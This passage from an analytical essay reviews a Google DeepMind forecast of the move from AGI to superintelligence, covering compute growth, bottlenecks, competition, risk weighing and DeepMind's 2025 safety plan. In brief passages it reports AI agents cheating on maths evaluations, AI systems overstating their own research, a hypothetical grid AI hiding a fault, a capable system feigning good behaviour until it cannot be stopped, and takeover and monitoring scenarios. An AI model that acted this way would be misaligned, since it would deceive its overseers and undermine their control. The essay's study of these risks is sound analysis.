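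Results were slightly better on an easier test, *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), which gives a coding agent an existing research program and four hours on a graphics processor to improve how the program trains a model. Across ten programs, agents succeeded sometimes but not reliably, and their success depended heavily on how much reasoning they could do first.

Hannah Fry, the mathematician who interviewed Kavukcuoglu for Google DeepMind's podcast, compared today's agents to climbers who are good at going up one mountain. She asked whether they could find a higher one, as researchers did when they replaced recurrent networks with the transformer, the design behind current language models. Kavukcuoglu thought it possible but said he hadn't seen it happen. If agents can only improve existing approaches, the loop should run into diminishing returns on each approach until people find a new one.

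For now, people still choose the goals of research and validate the results, according to Axios. These are the parts that are hardest to score. Genewein expects validation to become difficult, so it could limit the self-improvement loop even if agents became excellent at everything else. Validation would also be tempting to automate, for the same reason that the lawyer's last two hours were so valuable to replace.

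Progress toward self-improvement is hard to measure. Anthropic's 26% relies on ratings by its own models. The subtitle of Owen and Bye's article, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", is a fair warning against relying on AI systems' own accounts of their research. Outsiders also can't fully check METR's assessment. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors.

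The companies' interests also differ. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when METR's report came out, and invertedpassion points out that signs of acceleration were good for its share price. Google has the opposite incentive in a safety report, because its safety rules call for stronger precautions once AI can greatly accelerate AI research. Each company reached the conclusion that suited its incentives at the time, though this doesn't make either finding false.

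Even if METR is right that progress has doubled, this could be a single jump. A company that gives all its researchers a good coding agent speeds up once, which raises k in the equations above and leaves e unchanged. Growth would be faster but still exponential. Evidence for an explosion would be a second and third speed-up, each caused by the better AI that the previous one produced. Genewein and colleagues recommend tracking indicators of research automation to look for this, which they call a relatively modest measure. It would require companies to release the kind of data that Anthropic withheld.

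## Bottlenecks, competition and the pace of the transition

The pace of AI progress determines how long people have to test new systems, adapt to them and make rules for them. If a thorough safety evaluation takes six months, evaluators can finish before the next model comes out when a company releases one a year, but two newer models will be out by then if it releases one every three months. Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Over that length of time, effective compute would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the 10× a year that Genewein and colleagues estimate, or about 140-fold if companies stopped increasing their spending.

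Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem* that fast progress has already caught governments and voters unprepared. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds ASI with methods like today's. Fast progress also leaves governments little time to prepare for milder dangers, since a new system of income support, for example, takes years to set up.

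Genewein and colleagues list several frictions that could slow or stop the move from AGI to ASI, and pair each with developments that might offset it. They treat the size of every friction as an open question.

### Running out of data

Scaling requires ever more training data, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Extra computing power helps most when developers increase model size and training data in roughly equal proportion, so a run with four times the computation needs about twice the data. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about 4× a year. At that rate, the need for data would double every year, and a new archive as large as all the data developers already had would support only one more year of growth.

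Images, audio and video postpone the shortage of training data, but people can't produce those fast enough either. Models can write new training data, but researchers have found that models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. For example, if each generation of models mentions a rare fact 20% less often than the data it learned from, after ten generations the fact appears about a tenth as often as it did at first.

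More computing power can offset a shortage of training data. Models can learn from the better answers they find through search, as AlphaZero did, and simulators can generate practice tasks in any quantity. DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent on a very large set of automatically generated tasks in simulated worlds. Genewein and colleagues conclude that a lack of data may slow progress without fundamentally blocking it. This is convincing for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, but less so for work such as diplomacy, which nobody can simulate well.

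### Diminishing returns to size

Even with enough data, each increase in scale brings a smaller improvement. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's error in predicting text falls roughly as

error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

Ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times as much. A small reduction in error can bring a useful new ability, so the formula is a poor predictor of what the larger model can do.

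Larger models also cost more to run. If a model needs ten times the computation for each answer, the same budget allows a tenth as many attempts at a problem. This is a serious drawback for methods that rely on long reasoning or many attempts. Developers partly avoid it with "mixture of experts" designs, which use only part of the network for each piece of text.

The hardware has a similar weakness, because thousands of chips have to exchange data during training. If they spend half their time waiting for data, doubling their calculating speed makes training only a third faster. Faster connections between chips or a different kind of hardware would help.

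### Power, chips and money

Companies also need electricity, land, chips and money to keep scaling. Agent groups and self-improvement depend on the same resources, since each additional agent or experiment uses computing power. Revenue from AI could pay for some of the growth, and better algorithms reduce how much growth is needed. Some people have proposed putting data centers in orbit, but Genewein and colleagues warn that rocket emissions could weaken the ozone layer and that crowded orbits make chains of collisions more likely.

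The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 1,000-fold if only some of the three sources of growth continued at their recent rates.

| What keeps improving or growing | Yearly growth | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 11.25× | 2.9 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.5× | 4.6 years |
| Hardware and spending | 3.75× | 5.2 years |
| Algorithms only | 3× | 6.3 years |
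| Hardware only | 1.5× | 17 years |

If spending stopped growing now, the thousandfold increase would arrive less than two years later. Progress would become slow relative to lawmaking only if algorithms also stopped improving.

### Shortcomings of today's methods

Koumpouras lists the limits of today's language models among the essay's main subjects. One limit is that a model stops learning when its training ends. An employee can learn from a mistake by the next day, but a model needs written notes or another round of training to do the same. Another limit is sample efficiency, or how much a learner gets from each example. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by age twenty, while public collections of training text have reached roughly 10,000 times that.

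Models also have trouble learning to act from records of other people's actions. Suppose the training data describes guards who know which doors are safe and open only those. A model learns that an opened door is a safe door. When it has to act, it opens a door at random and infers from its own choice that the door is safe. Genewein and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Letting the model try doors and see what happens would fix this, but more records of the guards wouldn't.

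These problems mainly slow scaling, because a larger model trained in the same way may still have them. They have eased somewhat with each generation of models, and developers may be able to keep adding components until the problems no longer matter. If that fails, progress would need a paradigm shift. Such a shift is also hard to make, because a new method may show its advantage only at large scale, and a company would have to spend heavily to reach that scale with chips and software designed for the old method.

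### The abstraction barrier

The most fundamental objection to today's methods is the hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human writing can't go beyond human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, and one of them, Alexander Lerchner, formulated it. On Lerchner's account, people get concepts such as "force" by experiencing the world and putting what they find into symbols, while a model receives the symbols ready-made. The model can recombine them faster than any person, but it can't discover a new basic concept by computation alone.

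The essay gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with all of that text limited to what scientists knew before Newton. According to the essay, this model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

That is probably true, but it doesn't separate machines from people very well. No person in 1650 could have reached general relativity either. The theory took more than two centuries of new mathematics and observations, and the model in the example can't make observations. Demis Hassabis has suggested a fairer test of whether an AI system could come up with general relativity, in which it is given the information Einstein had in the early 1900s. In 2025, he said the answer was clearly no.

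Recent mathematical results don't settle the question. The AI systems that tackled the Exponential Time Hypothesis worked on a problem people had already formulated, in terms people had already defined. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes this kind of creativity, which explores an existing way of thinking, from the kind that creates a new one, and Lerchner's barrier concerns only the second kind.

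If the barrier is real, it could keep a single AI system near human level, though large groups of such systems might still amount to an ASI. To overcome it, AI would have to form concepts from raw observations and test them in the physical world. Self-improvement that depended on new concepts could then go no faster than those experiments. But the barrier would offer little protection from more immediate dangers. An AI system doesn't need a new concept to find a flaw in a bank's software, win a voter's trust or do an accountant's job.

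### Switching between pathways

Genewein's essay argues that the pathways compound, so progress on one makes progress on another more valuable. If cheaper computing lets a company run twice as many agents, and better coordination gets 50% more out of each, the company's output triples. He also expects economic and geopolitical competition to redirect effort to the others when one pathway stalls. The June report similarly states that developers may pursue new paradigms more intensely if scaling hits a ceiling.

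There is already some evidence that developers are shifting towards training that depends less on human text. According to Genewein and colleagues, later stages of training have begun over the past year to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. Many of these stages use artificial practice tasks, so a shortage of human text affects them less.

Investors have also turned to self-improvement. Axios reports that Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for it, and that Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, which she co-founded, to lead such work at OpenAI. This is weaker evidence for Genewein's argument, because investors may have found self-improvement promising even if scaling had not stalled.

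The argument works best for frictions that affect one pathway. Developers who run short of text can still improve how agents share work, and if communication costs among agents are the problem, they can still design a better model. The argument works badly for a shortage of electricity, because a company that gives up on larger models and runs more agents still needs power. More money may not help either, since companies bidding for a fixed supply of chips only raise the price.

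If each of the four pathways has a 50% chance of stalling and the causes are unrelated, the chance that all four stall is about 6%. But if a power shortage has a 30% chance of stopping all of them together, that chance is at least 30%. When the pathways share a bottleneck, having four of them is a much weaker reason to expect progress to continue, whether or not one wants it to.

A limit on electricity would still be unlikely to stop progress completely. Suppose AI developers could get no additional electricity, but each year's chips did 1.4× as much computation per unit of electricity as the previous year's. If algorithms kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow 4.2× a year, or a thousandfold in 4.8 years. If algorithms improved only 2× a year because researchers had less electricity for experiments, the same growth would take 6.7 years. A shortage would also make it more valuable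 to find a more efficient paradigm, such as analog computing.

Genewein and colleagues argue that AI would stall at exactly human level only if several frictions were hard blockers. That is true, but a stall at any exact level is unlikely. Progress could still slow for years anywhere in the enormous gap between a median person and a system that outperforms 20,000 experts. With low confidence, Genewein and colleagues expect AI either to level off before AGI or to move fairly smoothly to a weak form of ASI.

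### Competition and deliberate slowing

Regulation could slow all four pathways. Genewein and colleagues think accidents, misuse or public opposition could lead governments to regulate, and cite research in which people supported regulation even when it meant delaying AI's benefits. A slower pace also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical advances.

A rule aimed at one pathway can leave the others open. If a government required a license for any training run above a certain size, developers could still run millions of copies of smaller models. The rule would also weaken as algorithms improve. At the 3× yearly rate, in four years a model just over the limit today would need only 1/81 as much computation to train.

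The larger obstacle is competition. Allan Dafoe, a co-author of the report and Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that technology "merely opens the door" and that military and economic competition forces people through it. Once one group gains an advantage from a technology, others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Genewein and colleagues expect the same pressure to work against national regulation, since development could move to countries with weaker rules.

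Political attitudes have sometimes fitted this account. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) reported that governments' desire to beat other countries seemed to have replaced their concern about existential risk. In the same article, Shane Legg said AI "can and should be regulated".

Competition is stronger in some areas than in others, though. The Bennett School's essay collection *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) challenges the idea that the United States and China are in a race only one can win. Falling costs support this view in ordinary commerce. If the cost of a given ability falls fourfold a year, a country that waits two years gets it for a sixteenth of the price. Waiting is much more dangerous in cyber conflict, where an opponent could use those two years to attack.

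### Anthropic's six-week delay

A recent decision by Anthropic shows how far one company can slow AI development on its own. On 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities, which directly slows the self-improvement loop.

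The training delay will probably slow the overall pace by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. If algorithms improve 3× a year, they become about 13% more efficient in six weeks, so the January run will get more out of the same chips. Competitors also keep working. If another company is ten days behind Anthropic in reaching some dangerous capability, a six-week delay postpones the capability's first appearance by at most ten days. If another company is ahead, the delay doesn't postpone it at all.

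Anthropic's stated purpose, however, was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of useful work on those problems could matter far more than a slightly later arrival of dangerous capabilities, but if the company makes little progress, the delay will have achieved almost nothing. Either way, Amodei's decision is evidence that competition doesn't rule out voluntary restraint. It is weak evidence of whether a company would accept a delay of a year, because this delay is a very modest sacrifice for a company whose research continues.

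### Slowing down together

A joint delay by the leading companies would avoid much of this problem, because a company that pauses for six months is less likely to lose customers if its competitors pause too. But competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because such agreements usually harm customers.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

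An antitrust waiver would have to be narrow, because companies could use a broad one to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors in the name of safety. But the risk of even an unsuccessful lawsuit gives executives a reason to avoid discussing a pause with each other. Regulators could clarify that companies may share information about dangers and safety tests, which would help with testing but wouldn't necessarily allow them to agree to delay a model. If the law required the delay, companies wouldn't need an agreement.

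A national law would still leave competition between countries, and each government would want proof that the others had slowed down too. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarizes a RAND strategy for the United States that includes investing in technology to verify possible agreements and getting better information about AI systems and computing power abroad. Its support for verification is notable because the strategy aims to secure American advantage. RAND reasons that nobody yet knows which course will be best, and that a government has fewer options if it can't check whether others are complying.

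## How the essay weighs the risks against the economic scale

Whether governments should try to slow AI, together or alone, depends on how the gains from rapid progress compare with the possible losses. Genewein and colleagues give detailed figures for the growth of computing power, but describe the dangers mostly in words and leave the largest questions about human welfare to others.

### Numbers for scale, words for risk

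The table shows how they express the main gains and dangers when they discuss trends in AI and the obstacles to progress.

| Subject | Figure | Time | Example or description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 10× a year | Ten years | More AI copies than people |
| Cost of a fixed workload | Falls 4× a year | Six, eight and ten years | Proofs, translated software, security flaws |
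| Medicine, climate science, productivity | None | None | Advances that a slowdown might delay |
| Loss of work | None | None | AI services that undercut workers |
| Failure of evaluation | None | "Soon" | Agents that cheated on mathematical problems |
| Misuse and accidents | None | None | Possible causes of a slowdown |

The figures measure computation, not benefit. Both a bank's fraud team and the people trying to defraud the bank can use cheaper computing. One of the essay's examples of work that could become cheap is finding nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux and drafting the fixes. For the same price, someone could discard the fixes and use the flaws to attack other people's computers. A larger forecast of economic scale therefore implies more possible harm as well as more possible good.

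The essay gives no figures for the benefits either. It does not estimate how many lives faster medical research would save, or how many would be lost because of a slowdown. Anyone comparing the gains with the losses would have to supply figures for both.

The difference has a fairly innocent explanation. Chip prices have a sixty-year record that anyone can extend. No society has built an ASI, so any probability of disaster would be a personal judgment. Such judgments vary a lot, and Bensinger and colleagues quote two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. He said that if he were advising governments, he would put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10%. On another occasion, he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%.

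Developers can set a condition for stopping without knowing the probability of a disaster. An engineer who can't say how likely a bridge is to collapse in a storm can still close it when the wind reaches 100 kilometers an hour. A similar rule for AI might be to halt a self-improvement loop if its monitors miss more than one in twenty planted faults.

Genewein and colleagues describe rules of this kind that others have adopted or proposed, but do not recommend a threshold of their own. Some laws impose extra requirements on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and some companies' policies allow for a pause when the evidence of safety is insufficient. Genewein and colleagues also predict that people might stop after something goes badly wrong, because a large, visible accident or a credible near miss could make further scaling politically or commercially impossible.

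### Harm as an obstacle to progress

The same authors list the main obstacles on the way to ASI in a table, along with what might counter each one. One obstacle is that people might deliberately slow AI down because of misuse, accidents, military or political abuse, and harm to society. The table lists economic and political pressure and an international race as what might counter this.

The essay considers accidents because they might interrupt progress, for example by leading to a ban, and treats the race as a force that speeds AI up again. This is sensible in a forecast of technical progress but backwards in an assessment of risk. The race probably makes accidents more likely, yet it appears where a reader would look for a remedy.

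The essay doesn't present the race as desirable. According to the essay, rivalry favors technologies that make a group more competitive, "irrespective of their implications for human welfare". But someone who reads only the table could easily miss this.

Their treatment of evaluation has a similar emphasis. The main worry in the table is that attempts to improve AI may stall or degenerate without tests that work above the human level. Safety and alignment appear in brackets. They are more direct in the longer discussion, where they call keeping AI safe and aligned as it becomes superhuman "a significant open problem".

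### Has Genewein judged the risks acceptable?

According to GIGAZINE, Google DeepMind researcher Tim Genewein ends the essay by pairing hoped-for advances in medicine, materials and clean energy with the pressure that the transition to ASI would put on society. Mentioning both doesn't establish how much pressure the advances would justify, or show that he considers the dangers worth it. Pressure on society is also milder than a permanent catastrophe, so even someone who thought the advances justified the pressure would have considered only part of the danger.

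The June report offers little support for this suspicion. It mentions that slowing AI down could delay medical advances and that such delays might destabilize societies, but it attributes this argument to others and presents the opposite one alongside it. It also says that a deliberate cap on the pace of progress may be an effective way to give societies time to adapt, which anyone who had concluded that the risks of going fast are acceptable would be unlikely to suggest.

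A likelier explanation is that the essay hardly addresses whether the risks are acceptable. The Institute's link preview for Genewein's essay asks, "How will we navigate the transition from AGI to ASI?" The editors may have written this line, so it is modest evidence of Genewein's own view, but it fits an approach that takes the transition more or less as given and asks how to prepare for it. Koumpouras likewise describes a call for immediate preparation.

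### Risks as research tasks

The wording fits much better with Genewein regarding the dangers as work to be done. The essay's opening summary presents what comes after AGI as a matter for research and governance. The June report begins with Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead but "can see plenty there that needs to be done", and its last section takes its title from the same line. The report describes the size of each obstacle, including accidents and misuse, as an open research question.

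This approach is useful because it gives researchers something specific to work on. Researchers who read about the evaluation problem can start designing a test right away, but they can't do much with an estimate that the risk is 10%.

The research agenda's weakness is that it doesn't say what to do if its tasks are unfinished when the systems arrive. Suppose reliable tests for superhuman systems take eight years to develop and ASI takes five. Somebody would have to decide whether to run untested systems for three years or wait, and the agenda wouldn't help with that decision. The essay gives some reason to expect such a gap, as it reports that models are exhausting benchmarks more and more rapidly and that creating new ones fast enough is already a problem.

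### Questions left outside the scope

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that they do not attempt an overall comparison. They exclude legal and regulatory constraints on AI from their forecasts, and they also leave out the question of how well human autonomy, freedom and dignity would survive AGI. When they speculate about what societies of superintelligent systems might look like, they add that "how thriving humans fit into the picture" is a more important and more difficult question, but beyond their scope.

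The June report treats the technical dangers as research tasks and leaves it to others to compare total gains with total losses. The essay probably does the same, since it has the same first author and covers the same subjects, and its summary mentions research and governance questions.

The strength of that excuse depends on the reader. A specialist reading a sixty-page technical report knows where to find the literature on catastrophe, and the report cites a good deal of it. Most people reading a short essay for the public will not look up that literature. The Institute also advertises the essay as covering risks alongside economic scale, which makes it harder to argue that risk was outside the essay's scope.

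Weighing the risks against the economic scale requires comparing them within one argument. The best defense of the essay is that the DeepMind Institute divides the subject among several essays. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan write about reading a model's written reasoning to catch scheming and deception, Jacobs and Imas about economic policy, and Stephen Cave about deciding which transformations society wants. But a reader can't get the comparison by combining essays that each cover a different part of the problem.

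Amodei (2024) handled the same difficulty differently. He devoted *Machines of Loving Grace* to what the world might look like if everything went right, and told readers so at the start. He explained that he usually talks about risks because market forces will bring many of AI's benefits anyway, while "the risks are not predetermined and our actions can greatly change their likelihood". He also worried that an AI company describing wonderful benefits can sound like a propagandist. His first argument applies well to Genewein's subject. Chips will keep getting cheaper whether or not an essay mentions it, so an extra page on what could go wrong is more likely to change something than an extra page on costs.

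In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) forecast even faster growth in the number of AI systems, and they also give a full chapter to ten "grand challenges", including AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and the concentration of power. They then ask which challenges people could safely leave to a well-aligned superintelligence, and which it would be too late to solve by then. A forecast of enormous scale can include a detailed treatment of risk, although MacAskill and Moorhouse needed a much longer work to do it.

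Early coverage suggests that general readers take away the large numbers more than the risks. The Chinese account on 凤凰网 has a headline about AI costs falling a million-fold. Koumpouras's article opens with a three-point summary that includes the tenfold yearly growth in computing power and faster discoveries in medicine and clean energy. The summary's only reference to danger is the need to prepare. Two news items are a small sample, and technology sites tend to feature big numbers, but a figure is also much easier to repeat than a paragraph about open problems.

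### Why a large gain doesn't settle the question

An invented example shows why the missing probabilities matter. Suppose a country can switch on a machine now or in ten years. If the machine works, the country's future is worth 1,000 points. Waiting ten years reduces that value by 1%, to 990. If the machine fails, the country permanently loses everything, so its future is worth nothing. Safety research during the ten years makes failure less likely.

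| Chance of failure now | Chance after ten years | Expected value of starting now | Expected value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 950 | 970 | Wait |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 985 | 985 | About equal |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 995 | 988 | Start now |

If the machine were worth a million times as much as anyone thought, every value in the table would grow a million-fold, and the better choice in each row would stay the same. The size of the gain doesn't affect the choice because failure would destroy the larger gain too. As a rough rule, waiting is better when it reduces the chance of failure by more percentage points than the percentage of value lost to the delay. Someone who knows only that the gain is huge can't tell which row of the table describes the world.

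This result depends on the failure being irreversible. If the country could repair a failed machine and try again ten years later, losing only another 1%, starting now at a 5% risk would be worth 999.5 points, compared with about 990 for waiting. Trying things early and fixing what breaks is a good policy for most technologies because their failures can be repaired, but it works badly for the few failures that leave nobody to make the repair.

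A large gain is a reason to build the machine eventually. If the country's future without it is worth 100 points, even a 5% risk looks worth taking at some point, at least by expected value. Some people would reject that calculation when everything could be lost, or when those who bear the risk haven't agreed to it. The economic scale in Genewein's forecast is therefore a fairly good argument for having very capable AI eventually, but a poor argument for having it soon.

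The example also assumes that the country can choose to wait. If a rival would switch on the same machine next year regardless, waiting alone might add very little safety, so the calculation also depends on the prospects for a joint slowdown.

### The view that extinction outweighs everything else

Bensinger and colleagues, whose institute (MIRI) expects ASI built with today's methods to cause human extinction, would put the world well above the first row of that table. They argue that AI progress will not stop at human level, that an ASI is very likely to pursue goals, that those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones, and that an ASI with the wrong goals would be lethal. If they are right, whether a workload costs $1 billion or $1,000 would not matter, because humans would be extinct.

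In Go, AI went within about a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. The essay cites this among other examples and predicts that AI will pass through human ability just as quickly in other fields, which would leave little time to notice a problem and correct it.

The prediction of extinction depends on several uncertain steps, but great caution can be justified even if extinction is far from certain. If there is an 80% chance that an ASI pursues goals, an 80% chance that those goals are wrong, and an 80% chance that the result is lethal, the chance of extinction is about 51%. Someone who gives each step only 50% still gets 12.5%, and the delay in the invented example was worthwhile when it reduced the risk by little more than one percentage point. This argument assumes that waiting would make ASI safer, which depends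 on researchers making progress in the meantime.

A better reply is that things would happen more slowly outside a game. Go has fixed rules and an immediate score, and a program can play millions of games against itself. An ASI trying to take over the world would have to deal with factories, armies and physical experiments. The slower pace would give people more chances to notice and respond, although Bensinger and colleagues could answer that a capable system would behave well until it was too late to stop it.

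Genewein and colleagues agree with MIRI that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. They call alignment an open problem, which neither supports nor refutes MIRI's pessimism about whether an ASI would have the right goals. In their June report, they thus accept the beginning of the argument for extinction without giving a reason to reject its conclusion. A reader who finds the intermediate steps convincing will take the economic forecast to show how quickly the danger is approaching.

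### The view that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that people exaggerate both the economic scale and the risk of catastrophe. It distinguishes inventing a method from developing products that use it, and both of these from adoption. Invention can be very quick, but adoption takes as long as people and organizations take to change. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt their layouts and retrained their workers around them. On this view, hospitals, courts and insurers would take a long time to find ways to use a billion cheap AI agents safely.

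Slow adoption would also make disasters less likely, because people would find faults while AI still had limited responsibilities. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control through familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They would rather make society resilient to many possible failures than reorganize it around one speculative catastrophe.

Genewein and colleagues mention this possibility in one sentence, describing a future in which AI's impact is profound but no larger than that of the internet or smartphones. This slightly understates the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who also count electricity as a normal technology and so allow for enormous change over several decades. The evidence on jobs so far fits their view reasonably well, since the wider economy has changed much less than AI's abilities have.

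Relying on slow adoption is risky because it mostly restrains careful people. A hospital may need five years to approve an AI system that a criminal can use immediately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't have to wait for any organization to change its procedures. In some cases, slow adoption makes things worse, because defenders are still testing their tools when attackers are already using theirs.

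Slow adoption by customers may do little to restrain AI laboratories. Genewein and colleagues compare artificial researchers with the 18-fold rise since the 1970s in the number of human researchers needed to sustain progress in chips. People take years to train, but a company could probably run about 20 times as many copies of an artificial researcher within hours by taking computing power from other work. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that experiments would still take time, but the company wouldn't first have to persuade thousands of cautious customers.

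The computer scientist Cal Newport goes further in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), a response to Anthropic employees who had said publicly that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligent machines, that scaling language models won't be nearly enough, and that recursive self-improvement is an old idea that lets people avoid the technical details. Genewein and colleagues agree that simply scaling up pretraining won't produce AGI or ASI, but they think developers might get there by continuing to add components, as they have for several years.

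Newport's essay also shows that people who doubt superintelligence will arrive still have to weigh risks and benefits. As its title indicates, he believes that trying to build superintelligence can do harm even if the attempt fails. If his doubts are right, the extreme benefits disappear along with the extreme dangers, leaving the ordinary harm that cheap AI can already cause.

### Published responses

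Published responses to the essay have mostly been news summaries, but the June report has attracted some comment. *A serious paper about the path to superintelligence*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, highlights the passage where Genewein and colleagues deny that an ASI could certainly cure ageing, upload human brains or reshape matter with nanobots. The newsletter's author suspects that people who bother to include such a list may well think an ASI could do these things, and adds that Demis Hassabis expects advanced AI to perform technological marvels.

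This is a weak inference about the authors, since Hassabis isn't one of them and they may have written the list only to answer other people's claims. It is a fair reading of the sentence, though, because denying that something is certain leaves it possible.

More discussion of risk wouldn't necessarily have won over the critics. Google DeepMind published a paper on AGI safety in April 2025, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it an "admirable effort" in Fortune (2025) but remained unconvinced. The suspicion in Faster, Please! that the authors privately expect an ASI to be able to reshape matter raises a harder problem for weighing gains against losses. If the suspicion is right, they expect far larger benefits than they describe, but such a system could also cause far greater harm than any they list.

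## Comparison with earlier Google DeepMind safety publications

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the April 2025 paper that Aguirre called admirable, is Google DeepMind's fullest public plan for preventing severe harm from AGI. It is 145 pages long and has about thirty authors, led by Rohin Shah. Genewein was not among them, but Samuel Albanie, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and the June 2026 report.

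### Four kinds of risk

The paper sorts dangers by how the harm comes about and who, if anyone, intends it. An AI system that runs a region's power grid could cause a blackout in all four of the ways it distinguishes:

- Misuse: a person tells the system to black out a city, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system does something it knows its developer wouldn't want, such as hiding a fault to keep its performance record clean.
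- Mistakes: the system overloads a power line because it doesn't know that the line needs maintenance. (This example is the paper's own.)
- Structural risk: the systems of several regions all make sensible purchases of reserve power at the same moment and together cause a shortage.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where a hostile person or the AI system itself is looking for a way around the safeguards. Mistakes involve no such opponent. Engineers already keep serious accidents rare through testing, backup systems and gradual introduction, and similar methods should work for AI, according to the paper. It also leaves out structural risk, because no developer can remove that risk by fixing one model, so new norms and institutions are needed.

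Leaving out the risk of mistakes is reasonable for systems near human level, but harder to defend as systems improve, because ordinary engineering depends on people recognizing faults. Leaving out structural risk matters more for a comparison with Genewein, because it includes job losses, collusion among agents and races between laboratories.

To prevent misuse, the paper proposes that developers identify a model's dangerous abilities early, restrict who can use them, and protect the model from theft. Against misalignment, it proposes two lines of defense. Developers first try to train a model whose goals match theirs, partly through amplified oversight. They then treat the model as a possible adversary, limiting what it can access and monitoring what it does, so that a training failure doesn't immediately lead to disaster.

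### What the plan assumes about progress

The plan assumes that developers will keep using roughly today's methods for the near future, and that AI won't stop improving when it matches the most capable people. It treats the arrival date of very capable systems as unknown, but considers 2030 plausible. It also assumes that AI systems that do research may start a feedback loop of accelerating progress, and that AI's general abilities won't make large jumps unless inputs such as computing power and research effort do too.

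The authors call this last assumption approximate continuity. It lets developers learn from each model before they build a slightly stronger one, but it doesn't guarantee them any particular amount of time to do so. If a laboratory improves its model in twelve equal steps a year, testers have a month for each step. If AI made research ten times as fast, the steps would be the same size, but testers would have about three days for each. The authors therefore suggest that AI may also have to take over more of the safety work.

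The 2025 plan's assumptions fit two of Genewein's four pathways much better than the other two. Scaling fits them almost exactly. Recursive self-improvement fits as long as each step stays small and AI speeds up safety work about as much as everything else. A paradigm shift contradicts the assumption that today's methods will stay in use, and a much better method could also cause a jump in ability. Agent coordination could cause such a jump without new computing power, as *Distributional AGI Safety* warns.

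### The level of ability it covers

The paper covers systems up to what it calls "Exceptional AGI", which match at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Its scope includes AI agents, systems that learn new concepts, and some aspects of self-improvement. It excludes goal drift, in which a system's aims gradually change, and new kinds of risk from superintelligence.

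This standard is much higher than the median person's ability, which Genewein and colleagues use to define AGI, but still far below their standard for ASI. The earlier paper assumes that AI will go on improving past the best humans. It leaves out superintelligence because its authors were planning for the systems they expected first.

Goal drift is an awkward omission from a discussion of self-improvement. If each model helps train the next, a slight change in one model's goals becomes the starting point for its successor. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might accept every difference and still end up, many generations later, with a system that nobody would have approved at the start.

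### Aguirre's objection and Shah's time horizon

Aguirre published his own position in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) a month before the paper appeared. He argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, mainly by limiting the computing power they can use. Companies could still build powerful tools that lack this combination. Someone who holds this view will be unconvinced by any plan for building AGI safely, however good its technical parts, especially one that excludes the new risks of superintelligence.

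Shah has since explained why his team doesn't try to solve the whole problem in advance. According to *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong about his interview with 80,000 Hours, the goal isn't "Know how to align ASI, or else do nothing." The team usually looks between three months and five years ahead. Shah stressed in the interview that he was giving his personal opinions.

This is a sensible way to run a research team, because problems that are close are easier to study. But how much progress happens in a fixed number of years depends on the pace. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows 10× a year, which is about 1.8× in three months and 100,000× in five years. If a 100,000× increase is enough to produce an ASI, preparing for one already falls within the five-year horizon.

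A commenter on LessWrong took Shah to mean that the team would support a pause if it saw imminent danger. That is a generous reading, since the quoted passage contains no such promise. Shah's answer also doesn't address Aguirre's objection that a company shouldn't begin something it doesn't know how to finish safely.

### How a critical capability level works

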